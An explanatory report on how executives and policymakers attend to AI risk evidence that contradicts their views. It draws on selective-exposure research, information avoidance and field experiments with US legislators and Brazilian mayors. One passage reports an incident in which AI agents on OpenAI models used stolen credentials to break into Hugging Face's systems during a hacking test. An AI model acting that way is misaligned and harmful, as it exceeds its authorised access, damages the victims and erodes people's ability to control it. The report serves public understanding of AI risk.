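# Whether executives and policymakers attend to AI risk information that contradicts their views

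## What counts as attending to unwelcome information about AI risk

Executives at AI companies, and the ministers, legislators and officials who regulate them, rarely test AI systems themselves. They depend on other people's reports about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of those reports conflict with what a leader already believes or favours. Psychologists call this unwelcome information counter-attitudinal. A leader may never receive it, may leave it unread, may read and dismiss it, or may accept it and later forget it. Much of the best research on how leaders respond to such information comes from policy fields other than AI.

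*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as labour market upheaval. Debate about frontier AI centres on misuse (such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon), loss of human control over AI systems, and large accidents in which a system people rely on fails badly.

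Informed people disagree about how big these dangers are. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says in its summary of the assessment that some experts call loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to matter. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that the assessment leaves substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk of biological weapons, given the practical barriers to making them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) for the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the group said 0.005 per cent or less and another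 quarter said 1 per cent or more.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks accumulates, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A leader can therefore go wrong by ignoring either warnings or reassuring evidence.

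### Hard reading for both sides

For executives and policymakers who are not worried about AI risk, the unwelcome information of 2026 is a security breach. In July, agents running on OpenAI models used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported on the breach in September. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People eventually stopped this attack, but the panel warned against taking that as assurance that people can keep agents under control. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair,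 said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system outside the laboratory.

A sceptic could argue that the breach is evidence of careless testing more than of danger in ordinary use. The agents were taking part in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, and Hindustan Times describes the lack of guardrails as part of the design.

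A randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is unwelcome information for people alarmed about AI risk. The team gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet alone, and the other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

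Few people had expected that result. By early 2025 one OpenAI model was outscoring 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed, against 12 per cent of the others. Anyone who had argued from test scores that chatbots were already turning amateurs into capable virologists needed to explain the result.

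However, the trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline numbers make it appear. So few people finished in either group that the team calculated only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3). In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and those novices, a very large effect looks unlikely, but a modest one remains quite possible.

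A repeat of the trial today could also produce a different result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI systems and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

An alarmed legislator can reasonably cite these limits, as long as she is equally strict with evidence she likes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone on computer-based biology problems. That study is limited too, because it didn't test laboratory work such as keeping cells alive. If the legislator dismisses the laboratory trial for its faults but takes the computer study at face value, she is judging evidence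 by whether she wants its conclusion rather than by its quality. This is motivated reasoning, and an executive who does the reverse is engaging in it too.

### Five steps at which information can be lost

Before a minister can use a trial's finding, someone has to get a summary to her. She then has to open it, judge what it is worth, and remember it months later when a relevant decision comes up. The finding can be lost at any of these steps, so each step needs its own measure.

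| Step | The information is lost when | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | nothing reaches the leader | share of intended recipients who receive it |
| Opening | the leader leaves it unread or skips the briefing | uptake: the share of people offered it who open it or attend |
| Weighing | the leader reads it and discounts it because of its conclusion | updating: the change in a belief after new evidence |
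| Remembering | the leader can no longer recall it | retention: what a person can still recall or use after a delay |
| Use | the leader recalls it but leaves it out of the decision | change in the decision |

The three middle steps match a list in *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of work in economics and psychology. Golman and his colleagues write that people avoid information by not looking at it, interpreting it with a bias or forgetting it.

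Measures of different steps are not interchangeable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry addresses the summary to 100 officials and 80 receive it. Forty open it, 20 change their estimate of the risk, ten remember the finding six months later, and five make a different decision. Counting opened files would suggest that the summary worked for half the officials who received it, while counting changed decisions would suggest that it worked for only five of the 100 addressed. Remedies also affect different steps. Mandated reporting, a legal duty to produce risk information and deliver it to a named recipient, mainly affects delivery and may do nothing for the 40 officials who received the summary but did not open it. A balanced briefing, which gives the strongest evidence for more than one position and states the uncertainty, should help mainly with weighing, if it helps at all.

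Change in belief is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because the right amount of change depends on the prior, which is what a person believed before seeing the evidence, and how firmly. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the ratio is 3, someone who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance should move to 75 per cent, but someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance would be right to move only to about 3 per cent.

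Parry and colleagues measured how forecasters weighed the laboratory trial's result. Three months after their first survey, they asked 65 of the forecasters the outbreak question again, by which time the forecasters had learned the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. An unchanged estimate does not necessarily mean that a forecaster was closed-minded. Eight of the 15 people who had predicted the trial best also kept their estimates, and they had little reason to change them because they had largely foreseen the result. The forecasters also saw one another's estimates between the two surveys, so the trial may not account for the whole shift. They were specialists answering a survey, which ensured that the information was delivered and opened. Their answers show how to measure weighing, but they are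 only a loose guide to what a busy minister would do with the same results.

### Inattention, avoidance and considered rejection

When a report goes unread, an observer can tell little about why, because inattention and information avoidance look the same from the outside. Inattention means leaving information unread because time is short, whatever its conclusion. For example, a minister may not have time to read the 2026 assessment by Bengio and colleagues, which runs to more than 150 pages. Information avoidance means declining information that is free or cheap and could be useful, because one would rather not know it.

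Golman and colleagues call avoidance active only if it meets two conditions. First, the person must know that the information is available, so a minister who never heard of a report cannot have avoided it. Second, the person must have free access to the information, or be unwilling to take it even if access were free. Skipping a document to save effort fails the second condition, because reading always takes time that could be spent on something else. The clearest evidence of active avoidance comes from people who give up money to stay ignorant. In one experiment described in their review, 16 per cent of participants were willing to forgo $10 rather than learn the result of a test for a sexually transmitted herpes virus.

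Researchers cannot easily put that choice to a cabinet, so the workable test for leaders is whether they treat agreeable and unwelcome reports differently when the two are equally useful and take the same effort to read. If officials open 20 per cent of each kind, they are probably short of time. If they open 30 per cent of the agreeable reports and 10 per cent of the unwelcome ones, overall uptake is still 20 per cent, provided the ministry sent out equal numbers of both. But the officials are now showing selective exposure, which means choosing information that agrees with one's views over information that does not.

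It is hard to make welcome and unwelcome information equally easy to obtain and equally useful. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, found that people are more inclined to acquire information when it seems important, when it is fresh in their minds and when they expect good news. Only the third concerns how welcome the news is, so a fair test must hold the other two constant. A memo about a break-in that fills the week's headlines will get more attention than one about last summer's laboratory trial, whatever its readers think of AI. Even in a careful comparison, distrust of a source can look like avoidance. An official who thinks an institute does shoddy work may skip its reports because he expects to learn nothing from them. Even if he is wrong about the institute, he is judging the reports' usefulness rather than trying to stay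 ignorant. An experimenter can reduce this problem by keeping the source, length and topic fixed and varying only the conclusion.

A leader who understands a warning, weighs it and then rejects it has attended to it. Golman and colleagues use "avoidance" to cover both biased reading and refusal to look. For leaders, it is more useful to limit the word to refusal to look, because a leader who reads with bias needs different help from one who does not read. A leader who has considered a finding before rejecting it should be able to state it accurately and give a reason that concerns its quality, and should apply the same reason to findings that suit him.

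Public statements seldom show whether a leader has attended to unwelcome information about AI risk. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, as Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* recounts, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated to the Security Council their calls for international cooperation on AI risks. Trump was rejecting a remedy, and a person can believe in a danger and still oppose a particular remedy for it. In the same month, his government and China's announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. None of this shows whether he read any given report or what he thought of it. A researcher would need a record of what reached him and his own estimate of the risk before and after he read it.

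## Why people choose agreeable information and avoid unwelcome information

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with one another or with something they have done. He argued that people who have committed themselves to a view or a decision avoid this discomfort by seeking information that supports it and neglecting information that challenges it. On this theory, an executive who has just approved the release of an AI model will want to read evidence that the model is safe, and a campaigner who has just demanded its withdrawal will want to read evidence that it is dangerous.

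Psychologists usually test whether people prefer agreeable information by offering them a choice of what to read or hear. In the standard procedure, described in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009), a researcher asks for a person's opinion or has the person make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. The person then sees a list of article titles or summaries, typically half supporting the opinion or decision and half challenging it, and the researcher records which ones the person picks. In one of the first such experiments, in 1961, mothers said whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, and they overwhelmingly chose to hear a speech that took their own side.

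In a later experiment, described by Golman and colleagues, Brock and Balloun (1967) played speeches through static that listeners could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers were keener to clear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that affirmed it, and non-smokers showed the opposite preference.

Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and found that laboratory experiments contradicted Festinger's prediction about as often as they confirmed it. Two reviews in the mid-1980s covered more than twice as many reports and found more support for the theory, at least among people strongly committed to their view.

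Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 67 reports containing 91 studies, with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 people. On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36), which the team calls a moderate preference. This corresponds to odds of 1.92 to one, or about a 66 per cent chance that someone choosing between a supportive article and a challenging one will pick the supportive one. Dolores Albarracín, one of the team, called it good news that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

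### When people pick the unwelcome report

Some groups in the meta-analysis strongly preferred agreeable information, and others preferred unwelcome information. The table gives the average d under different conditions. A negative d means people preferred unwelcome information.

| What differed between groups | Weaker preference for agreement | Stronger preference for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the task at hand | −0.39 (unwelcome information more useful) | 0.54 (agreeable information more useful) |
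| Quality of the material on offer | 0.00 (low) | 0.41 (high) |
| Connection to lasting values | 0.24 (low) | 0.51 (high) |
| Confidence in one's own view | 0.23 (high) | 0.45 (low) |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.11 (low) | 0.69 (high) |
| Subject | 0.20 (business) | 0.46 (politics) |

Usefulness matters most for people who write reports for leaders, because it can reverse the preference for agreeable information. People who expected to debate an issue chose more material from the other side because they needed to know which arguments they would have to answer. A legislator about to question an AI company's chief executive in public has the same reason to read evidence she dislikes. But the finding comes from only 11 of the 300 groups, and someone who reads a report in order to rebut it may learn little from it.

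Hart and colleagues found that people clearly preferred material they agreed with when it was high in quality, but showed no such preference when it was low in quality. They rated material as high in quality if it came from an expert and low if it came from a novice or a peer. They interpret the result as self-defence, since a weak opposing argument is not threatening. If they are right, a hostile reader is more likely to be put off by a careful expert report than by a sloppy one.

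People preferred agreeable material more strongly when they doubted their view, or their ability to form accurate ones, and when they were strongly committed to their position, for instance because they had justified it to an audience or expected to. In the studies that varied commitment directly, the preference was d = 0.43 when commitment was high and d = 0.15 when it was low. Politicians and chief executives routinely defend their positions in public. Hart and colleagues did not find that the preference weakened when an issue had important consequences for the person choosing, although they had expected it to.

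Few of the people in these studies resembled leaders. University students made up 84 per cent of the groups and high-school students another 12 per cent. The 13 remaining groups, which had other or mixed participants, showed a stronger preference (0.66). Hart and colleagues suggest that older people may have more settled views and more practice at choosing information that suits them. The figure for business is low, but much of that research asked people to make invented decisions, like the one about the store manager, which is different from the position of an executive whose career depends on a product.

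### Giving up money to avoid the other side

In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017) tested whether people would accept a chance at a smaller prize to avoid reading opposing views. In September 2015, shortly after the US Supreme Court had ruled on same-sex marriage, they asked 202 Americans whether it should be legal everywhere in the country. Participants were then asked to read eight statements arguing against their own view and answer a question about each, in return for entry into a draw for $10. They could switch to eight statements supporting their view, but the prize would then be $7.

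Of the 202 participants, 127 (63 per cent) took the smaller prize. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage did so at similar rates (64 and 61 per cent). When the team repeated the experiment with 245 other Americans, 62 per cent took the smaller prize.

Participants gave up only a chance of an extra $3, and the researchers didn't tell them how large the chance was. If one of the 202 people won the draw, that chance was worth about a cent and a half to each of them. Frimer and colleagues also acknowledge that they offered no neutral reading, so the 63 per cent may include people who enjoy hearing their own side as well as people who dislike hearing the other.

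For a later study in the same paper, the team asked 146 Canadians, a month before the 2015 federal election, how interested they were in hearing other people's reasons for how they planned to vote. Compared with undecided voters, who served as the neutral baseline, supporters of the left-wing New Democrats and of the Conservatives were both more interested in hearing from their own side. Only the New Democrats were clearly less interested in hearing from opponents. The sample included only 28 Conservatives, so the study could have missed a modest aversion among them.

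In the election studies, people knew less about their opponents' reasons than about their allies', and felt less well informed about them, so they were not avoiding the other side's case simply because they had heard it too often. When asked about same-sex marriage, people expected that hearing an opponent's case would make them angrier and take more effort than hearing an ally's, and that it would damage their relationship with the speaker. These expectations statistically accounted for part of their reluctance to listen.

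The paper's closest parallel to AI risk is a question about climate change. On a scale from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested), 134 people who accepted that humans are warming the climate averaged 43 for hearing from someone who agreed and −3 for hearing from a denier. The 29 deniers averaged 1 for a fellow denier and −14 for a believer, but that difference was not statistically reliable in so small a group. On this topic, the people who accepted the danger showed the clearer preference for their own side. Across all five studies, liberals and conservatives preferred their own side almost equally, with an effect size (d) of about 0.6 for each group. That is larger than the average Hart and colleagues found, but it is based mostly on what people said they would like to hear, and the participants were paid online volunteers who had already taken a side.

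### What people gain by not knowing

Standard economic theory does not easily explain why someone would give up money to learn less. In that theory, information is valuable only because it improves decisions, and people can ignore anything useless. A person should therefore never turn down free, accurate information, unless ignorance brings an advantage in dealing with other people. Golman and colleagues conclude in their review that people may turn it down anyway, because they also care directly about what they believe. A belief can be pleasant or painful to hold whether or not anyone acts on it.

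The simplest motive for avoiding information is to spare one's feelings. Investors look at their portfolios less when the stock market is down, which economists call the ostrich effect. In the herpes experiment, far fewer participants (5 per cent) gave up $10 to avoid their result for the type of the virus that most of them considered less serious.

People also avoid information that threatens their self-image. In an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011), participants took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks, and then received a hint of how they had done. Those whose hint was worse than they had expected were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to see it. Research on AI risk can threaten self-image in the same way. A finding that a company's model could help a terrorist calls into question the judgement of the executive who released it. The same is true for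 a regulator who spent years warning of a danger that a trial then fails to find.

Not knowing can also help a person function. Golman and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher might teach better, at least for a while, without seeing the students' ratings, and that investors who don't check their portfolios may be less likely to sell in a panic. A negotiator who avoids facts that favour the other party may bargain harder and get a better deal, though at a higher risk of deadlock. Ignorance can also make it easier for people to act selfishly, because they never learn whom they are hurting.

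Even where fear is plausible, it may explain only a small part of people's failure to collect information. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Among those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never returned for the result, and 23 per cent of these non-returners, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested, said they had been afraid to learn it. The true share could be higher, because some people may have been unwilling to admit to fear.

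### The same choices without the feelings

Economists have shown that a reader with no feelings about the answer can still favour agreeable sources. One explanation is that he has reason to trust a source more when it agrees with him. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that a model is safe. An institute whose work he doesn't know is about to report on it, and he thinks it equally likely that the institute is careful and always right or careless and no better than a coin toss. If it reports that the model is safe, he should raise his estimate that the institute is careful from 50 to 64 per cent. If it reports that the model is dangerous, he should lower that estimate to 17 per cent, because a careless institute is much more likely than a careful one to report something he considers improbable.

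An executive can come to favor sources that agree with him even if he doesn't want either answer to be true. Suppose he believes an AI model is safe, and one institute agrees while another reports that it is dangerous. Given his belief, he can reasonably conclude that the second institute is less reliable and turn to the first one next year. But if the model is in fact dangerous, he has lowered his opinion of the institute that was right.

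Limited attention is another explanation, and it applies even when readers know exactly how reliable each source is. Nunnari and Montanari (2025), in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Latin for "hear the other side"), tested it in an online experiment with 201 Americans. A computer drew a ball from an urn of ten blue and red balls, and participants could earn a dollar by guessing its colour correctly. They knew how many balls of each colour the urn held, and blue balls always outnumbered red ones. Before guessing, they could consult one expert, either Blue or Red. Some experts of each type knew the ball's colour and reported it truthfully. When they didn't know, Blue experts always said blue and Red experts always said red.

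A participant who expects a blue ball often does better with a Blue expert. Blue experts mislead only when the ball is red, and red is the less likely colour. The Red expert becomes the better choice only when Red experts are sufficiently more reliable. The precise condition is

share of Red experts who don't know < (chance of red ÷ chance of blue) × share of Blue experts who don't know

Nunnari and Montanari ran four versions of the game, each with different participants. The accuracy figures in the table follow from the game's design and assume that the participant makes the best possible use of the expert's answer.

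| Chance of a blue ball | Experts who know the colour | Accuracy after asking Blue | Accuracy after asking Red | Choices of the Blue expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blue 50%, Red 50% | 80% | 70% | 66.3% |
| 80% | Blue 50%, Red 50% | 90% | 80% | 70.2% |
| 60% | Blue 30%, Red 70% | 72% | 82% | 24.0% |
| 80% | Blue 30%, Red 70% | 86% | 80% | 24.3% |

When the experts were equally reliable, participants chose the agreeable one about two times in three. That is close to the rate implied by the meta-analysis, even though the task involved coloured balls, a subject on which people have no ideology. A two-to-one preference for agreeable sources therefore doesn't show, by itself, that people are protecting their feelings.

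The theory of limited attention predicted choices less accurately in the other half of the experiment. When Red experts were more reliable, participants chose them about three-quarters of the time, whether or not this was the better option. In the last version, asking them was the worse option, and participants guessed less accurately than if they had ignored the experts and always said blue. Nunnari and Montanari conclude that people gave too little weight to the mix of balls in the urn and followed a simple rule of asking the more reliable source.

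This result suggests that people will consult a source that leans against their view when they can see that it is more reliable. But participants in the experiment knew the exact share of informed experts. No one can give a minister such a figure for an AI company or a safety institute, so she may judge each one's reliability by whether it agrees with her.

Hart and colleagues found that people who had just received support for their view showed less preference for agreement (0.16) than people who had received neither support nor challenge (0.38). Festinger's theory predicts this, because reassured people have less to defend. The result is harder to explain if readers are only calculating how best to use limited attention.

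Experiments conflict on whether mental strain weakens or strengthens people's preference for agreeable information. In one, distracted participants lost the preference, which suggests that selecting agreeable information takes deliberate effort. In another, time pressure raised the preference from 0.26 to 0.99 among people preparing to express an opinion. Hart and colleagues include both experiments, and the second is closer to a minister's working conditions.

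### A rule for when to read

A simple rule puts these explanations side by side. A person reads a report if the following sum is above zero:

(chance of changing the decision × gain from the change) − reading cost + feeling about the content

Suppose an official has two reports on her desk. In arbitrary units, the effort of reading either report counts as −3, and changing her decision for the better would be worth 50. The unwelcome report has a 10 per cent chance of improving her decision, and she expects reading it to feel bad (−4). The agreeable report has only a 5 per cent chance, but she expects to enjoy it a little (+1).

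Unwelcome report: 0.10 × 50 − 3 − 4 = −2

Agreeable report: 0.05 × 50 − 3 + 1 = 0.5

She skips the unwelcome report and reads the agreeable one. Without her feelings, the unwelcome report would have a value of 2 and the agreeable one −0.5, so she would do the reverse. Her feelings lead her to miss the report that is twice as likely to improve her decision.

She could also skip a report for reasons unrelated to her feelings. If she distrusts the institute and puts the chance of changing her decision at 4 per cent, the unwelcome report is worth 0.04 × 50 − 3 = −1. If instead the burden of reading rises from 3 to 6 in a frantic week, both reports are worth less than zero (−1 and −3.5) and she reads neither.

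These causes call for different remedies. A short summary that cut the effort of reading from 3 to 1 would bring the unwelcome report's total value, including how it makes her feel, to exactly zero. If the report instead arrived just before a decision it could affect, and its chance of mattering rose to 15 per cent, the total would be 0.5 and she would read it. The second remedy fits the finding that people choose unwelcome information when they need it for a task.

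Sending people more reports of the same kind gives them more to read without reducing their dread. David Hagmann, who co-wrote the review of information avoidance, told the American Economic Association that giving people more facts may be a poor strategy if they avoid information that threatens their views. He suggested that building personal relationships with them might work better.

No one has measured these quantities for a real official. The rule also treats them as separate, but they may overlap. In the same-sex marriage study, people who expected an opponent's case to anger them also expected it to take extra effort, and Frimer and colleagues combined anger and effort in a single scale.

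### Why media diets look more mixed

A critic could object that people's everyday reading and viewing is less one-sided than these experiments suggest. Hart and colleagues cite a 2004 Pew Research Center survey in which 34 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats said they regularly watched Fox News, a channel with a conservative audience. For CNN, the figures were 19 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats.

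Even with a two-to-one preference for agreeable articles, someone who picks 30 will read about ten that disagree with him. In the Pew survey, Republicans were about 1.7 times as likely as Democrats to watch Fox regularly, which is close to the ratio in the experiments. Individual programmes drew more lopsided audiences. Republicans were about five times as likely as Democrats to regularly watch *The O'Reilly Factor*, a conservative talk show. Hart and colleagues found the same average preference, 0.36, in 257 laboratory groups and 43 field groups. But the field studies also offered people a choice between two sides, so they don't measure everything a person reads in a week.

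What media people consume also depends on what is available. Frimer and colleagues describe a study of the 1940 US presidential election in which Republicans consumed mainly pro-Republican media while Democrats consumed equal amounts from each side. Sears and Freedman later pointed out that the Republican Party had spent more than twice as much on its campaign, so there was more Republican material for everyone to come across. After allowing for that, they concluded that the Democrats had been more selective than the Republicans.

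People who strongly prefer agreeable information may still read a mix of views. People can also see mostly one side without preferring it, which Freedman and Sears called de facto selective exposure. This is probably common among leaders, because their staff and colleagues choose much of what they read. An executive at an AI company works among people who decided to build AI, and the director of a safety campaign works among people who fear it, so both may see mostly agreeable reports without ever declining an unwelcome one.

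## Whether officials open the reports and data sent to them

In late 2017, researchers offered 2,346 US state legislators free polling on their own voters' opinions as part of an experiment. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports that only 11 per cent of the legislators opened the data. In a second study, 2.3 per cent did. Legislators who had looked at the polling were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions than those who had not.

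The figures were low despite a careful effort to get legislators to look at the data. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) describes the first study. The researchers used a large national survey to estimate support in each district for eight policies, including a higher minimum wage, background checks for gun buyers and a ban on abortion. They hired a design firm to build a website called District Pulse and tested it with current and former legislators and their staff. They then sent each legislator a personal link and password in three rounds of emails, followed by a phone call. The emails stressed that the project was non-partisan and that public money had paid for the survey. No legislator or staff member wrote back to question its credibility.

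The site required a password, so the researchers could see who logged in. Half the legislators could find estimates for their own district there, while the other half, the comparison group, could find only figures for one of four regions that together cover the country. Everyone saw polling on only four of the eight policies.

At least two weeks later, an academic with no apparent connection to the project surveyed the legislators who had logged in, asking them to guess what percentage of their constituents would agree with each policy. Their guesses missed the estimated support in their districts by an average of 17.5 percentage points on policies for which they had seen district polling, 15.8 where they had seen regional polling and 17.9 where they had seen none. The differences between these averages are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

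Only 55 of the 256 people who had logged in answered the survey. With so few answers, Kalla could not rule out that the district polling had cut the average error by as much as 6 points, or a third. The survey also cannot show at what stage the information was lost, since legislators would have guessed badly whether they distrusted the figures or believed them but forgot them.

### What a low opening rate hides

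When few people open a report, even a large effect on its readers almost disappears from the average:

average effect on everyone invited = share who open it × effect on those who open it

If the polling had brought its readers' guesses 10 points closer to the truth, the average improvement across all the invited legislators would have been 1.1 points with 11 per cent uptake and 0.23 points with 2.3 per cent.

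Effects this small are very hard to detect, because halving the share of legislators who open the data quadruples the number a study needs. If 100 legislators were enough when everyone opened the data, a study comparing invited with uninvited legislators would need about 8,300 if 11 per cent opened it and about 189,000 if 2.3 per cent did. Both figures exceed the total number of state legislators in the United States, which is about 7,400.

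The researchers used the regional polling to avoid this problem. They compared legislators who logged in and found district figures with legislators who logged in and found regional ones, rather than comparing everyone invited with everyone else. Both groups had been curious enough to look, so curiosity could not explain a difference between them. But the comparison does not cover the 89 per cent who never logged in, who might have learned more or less from the polling than those who looked.

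Fourteen per cent of Democratic legislators opened the polling data, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. Earlier research by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron had found that conservative politicians in particular overestimated how conservative their voters were, so the data probably held more unwelcome news for Republicans. The gap could therefore reflect avoidance of bad news, but it could also reflect lower trust in academic pollsters among Republicans. Since 86 per cent of Democrats didn't open the data either, most of the non-opening needs an explanation that applies to both parties.

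The simplest explanation is that some legislators never saw the invitation, because assistants often handle their email. Others may have seen it and thought the polling useless. Kalla suggests that legislators may care more about their most influential constituents than about the average voter, or may follow their national party regardless of what their district thinks. Two-thirds of those surveyed said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' preferences than to try to change them. But on policies for which they had seen no polling, their positions already matched those of a clear majority in their district about 80 per cent of the time, so they might reasonably expect polling to change few of their votes.

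### Mayors who gave up prizes for research

In Brazil, local leaders showed far more interest in research. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in 2,150 municipalities, run with the help of the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that most of the country's local governments belong to. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide powers over local policy, so they resemble heads of government more than legislators do.

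The first experiment measured how much officials would give up to learn a research finding. At 14 of the association's conferences, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, spent half an hour answering questions privately on a tablet. They estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial of such a programme, carried out in Colombia, Jamaica or the United States.

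Each official had 100 tickets in a prize draw for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result. He named the most he would give up, and a computer then picked a number at random. If that number was no higher than his bid, he gave up that many tickets, rather than the number he had bid, and saw the result. An official does best by bidding what the result is worth to him, since a lower bid wouldn't reduce the number of tickets he gives up for it and could keep him from seeing a result he wanted.

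The average bid was 45 tickets, and 99 per cent of officials bid something. In a separate exercise with gift cards, officials valued a ticket at about 80 US cents, so the average bid was worth about $36, or between 0.4 and 0.9 per cent of a mayor's monthly wage. But the officials had just been given the tickets, and might have bid less if they were using their own money. Also, only 38 per cent of the mayors at the conferences agreed to take part, and those interested in education policy may have been more likely to join.

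Officials whose municipalities already ran an early childhood programme were among the highest bidders. They had the most to lose from a disappointing result, which would suggest that they had spent public money badly. If they had mainly feared bad news, they should have bid less than the others. Hjort and colleagues suggest that accurate information was worth more to officials who had a programme to run.

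The officials also changed their estimates in response to the results. On average, they gave about one-third of the weight to the study and two-thirds to their earlier estimate. Someone who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and learned that a study had found 0.1 would move to about 0.3. Officials did not resist worse-than-expected results more than better-than-expected ones. However, 28 per cent did not change their estimates at all. Some of them may have changed their minds by too little to record, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

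For the second experiment, the team chose 1,818 mayors who were attending a large convention in Brasília in late 2016, shortly before a new term began. The team invited 881 of them, selected at random, to a 45-minute session on increasing local tax revenue. An experienced local instructor explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay taxes, described the trials that had shown this and handed out a short printed brief. To attend, mayors had to give up another session or time with other politicians, and 37.9 per cent of those invited came.

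Surveyors phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the uninvited group, 32 per cent of municipalities were sending tax reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that a mayor's attendance at the session raised the chance that the municipality sent reminders by 10 percentage points. The margin of error is wide, from roughly zero to 21 points. Across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was about 4 points.

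When asked how well reminder letters worked, mayors and tax officials in the municipalities that had attended the session also gave answers about 20 per cent closer to the figure presented there. The tax officials had not been at the session, so the finding had probably spread within the town hall. But Hjort and colleagues can't tell how much of the change in policy was due to the evidence. Some mayors may have learned for the first time that reminder letters existed, and a bare recommendation to send them might have worked just as well.

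### Why interest was so much higher in Brazil

The two countries' experiments differed in almost everything that could affect whether an official takes up an offer of information.

| | US polling website | Brazilian bids | Brazilian session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | voters' views on eight contested policies | effect of early childhood programmes on test scores | effect of reminder letters on tax payment |
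| Cost to the official | logging in during a working day | tickets for a prize draw | 45 minutes at a convention |
| Practical use | might show that a position was unpopular | could help in choosing or running a programme | offered a cheap way to raise revenue |
| Invitation | emails and a call from an unfamiliar project | a request in person at a familiar association's conference | email and text message for an event the association helped organise |
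| Uptake | 11 and 2.3 per cent | 99 per cent of participants bid something | 37.9 per cent |

To find topics useful to Brazilian mayors, the team interviewed and surveyed 60 of them about what they wanted to know, then looked for research that fitted. Local governments were short of money at the time, and reminder letters could raise more revenue at little cost or political risk. American legislators had not asked for polling, and some of it covered policies, such as immigration and abortion, on which changing sides can do a politician serious political damage.

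How the Brazilian mayors received the findings also seems to have mattered. More than a third of invited mayors came to hear the findings in person, but when the team later emailed a link to the printed brief to those who had missed the session, few clicked on it. The subject and the evidence were the same, so neither can explain the difference. The comparison isn't a clean test of the format, because the mayors who received the link had already passed up the session. It does suggest that mayors shouldn't be expected to open an email just because other mayors valued what was in it.

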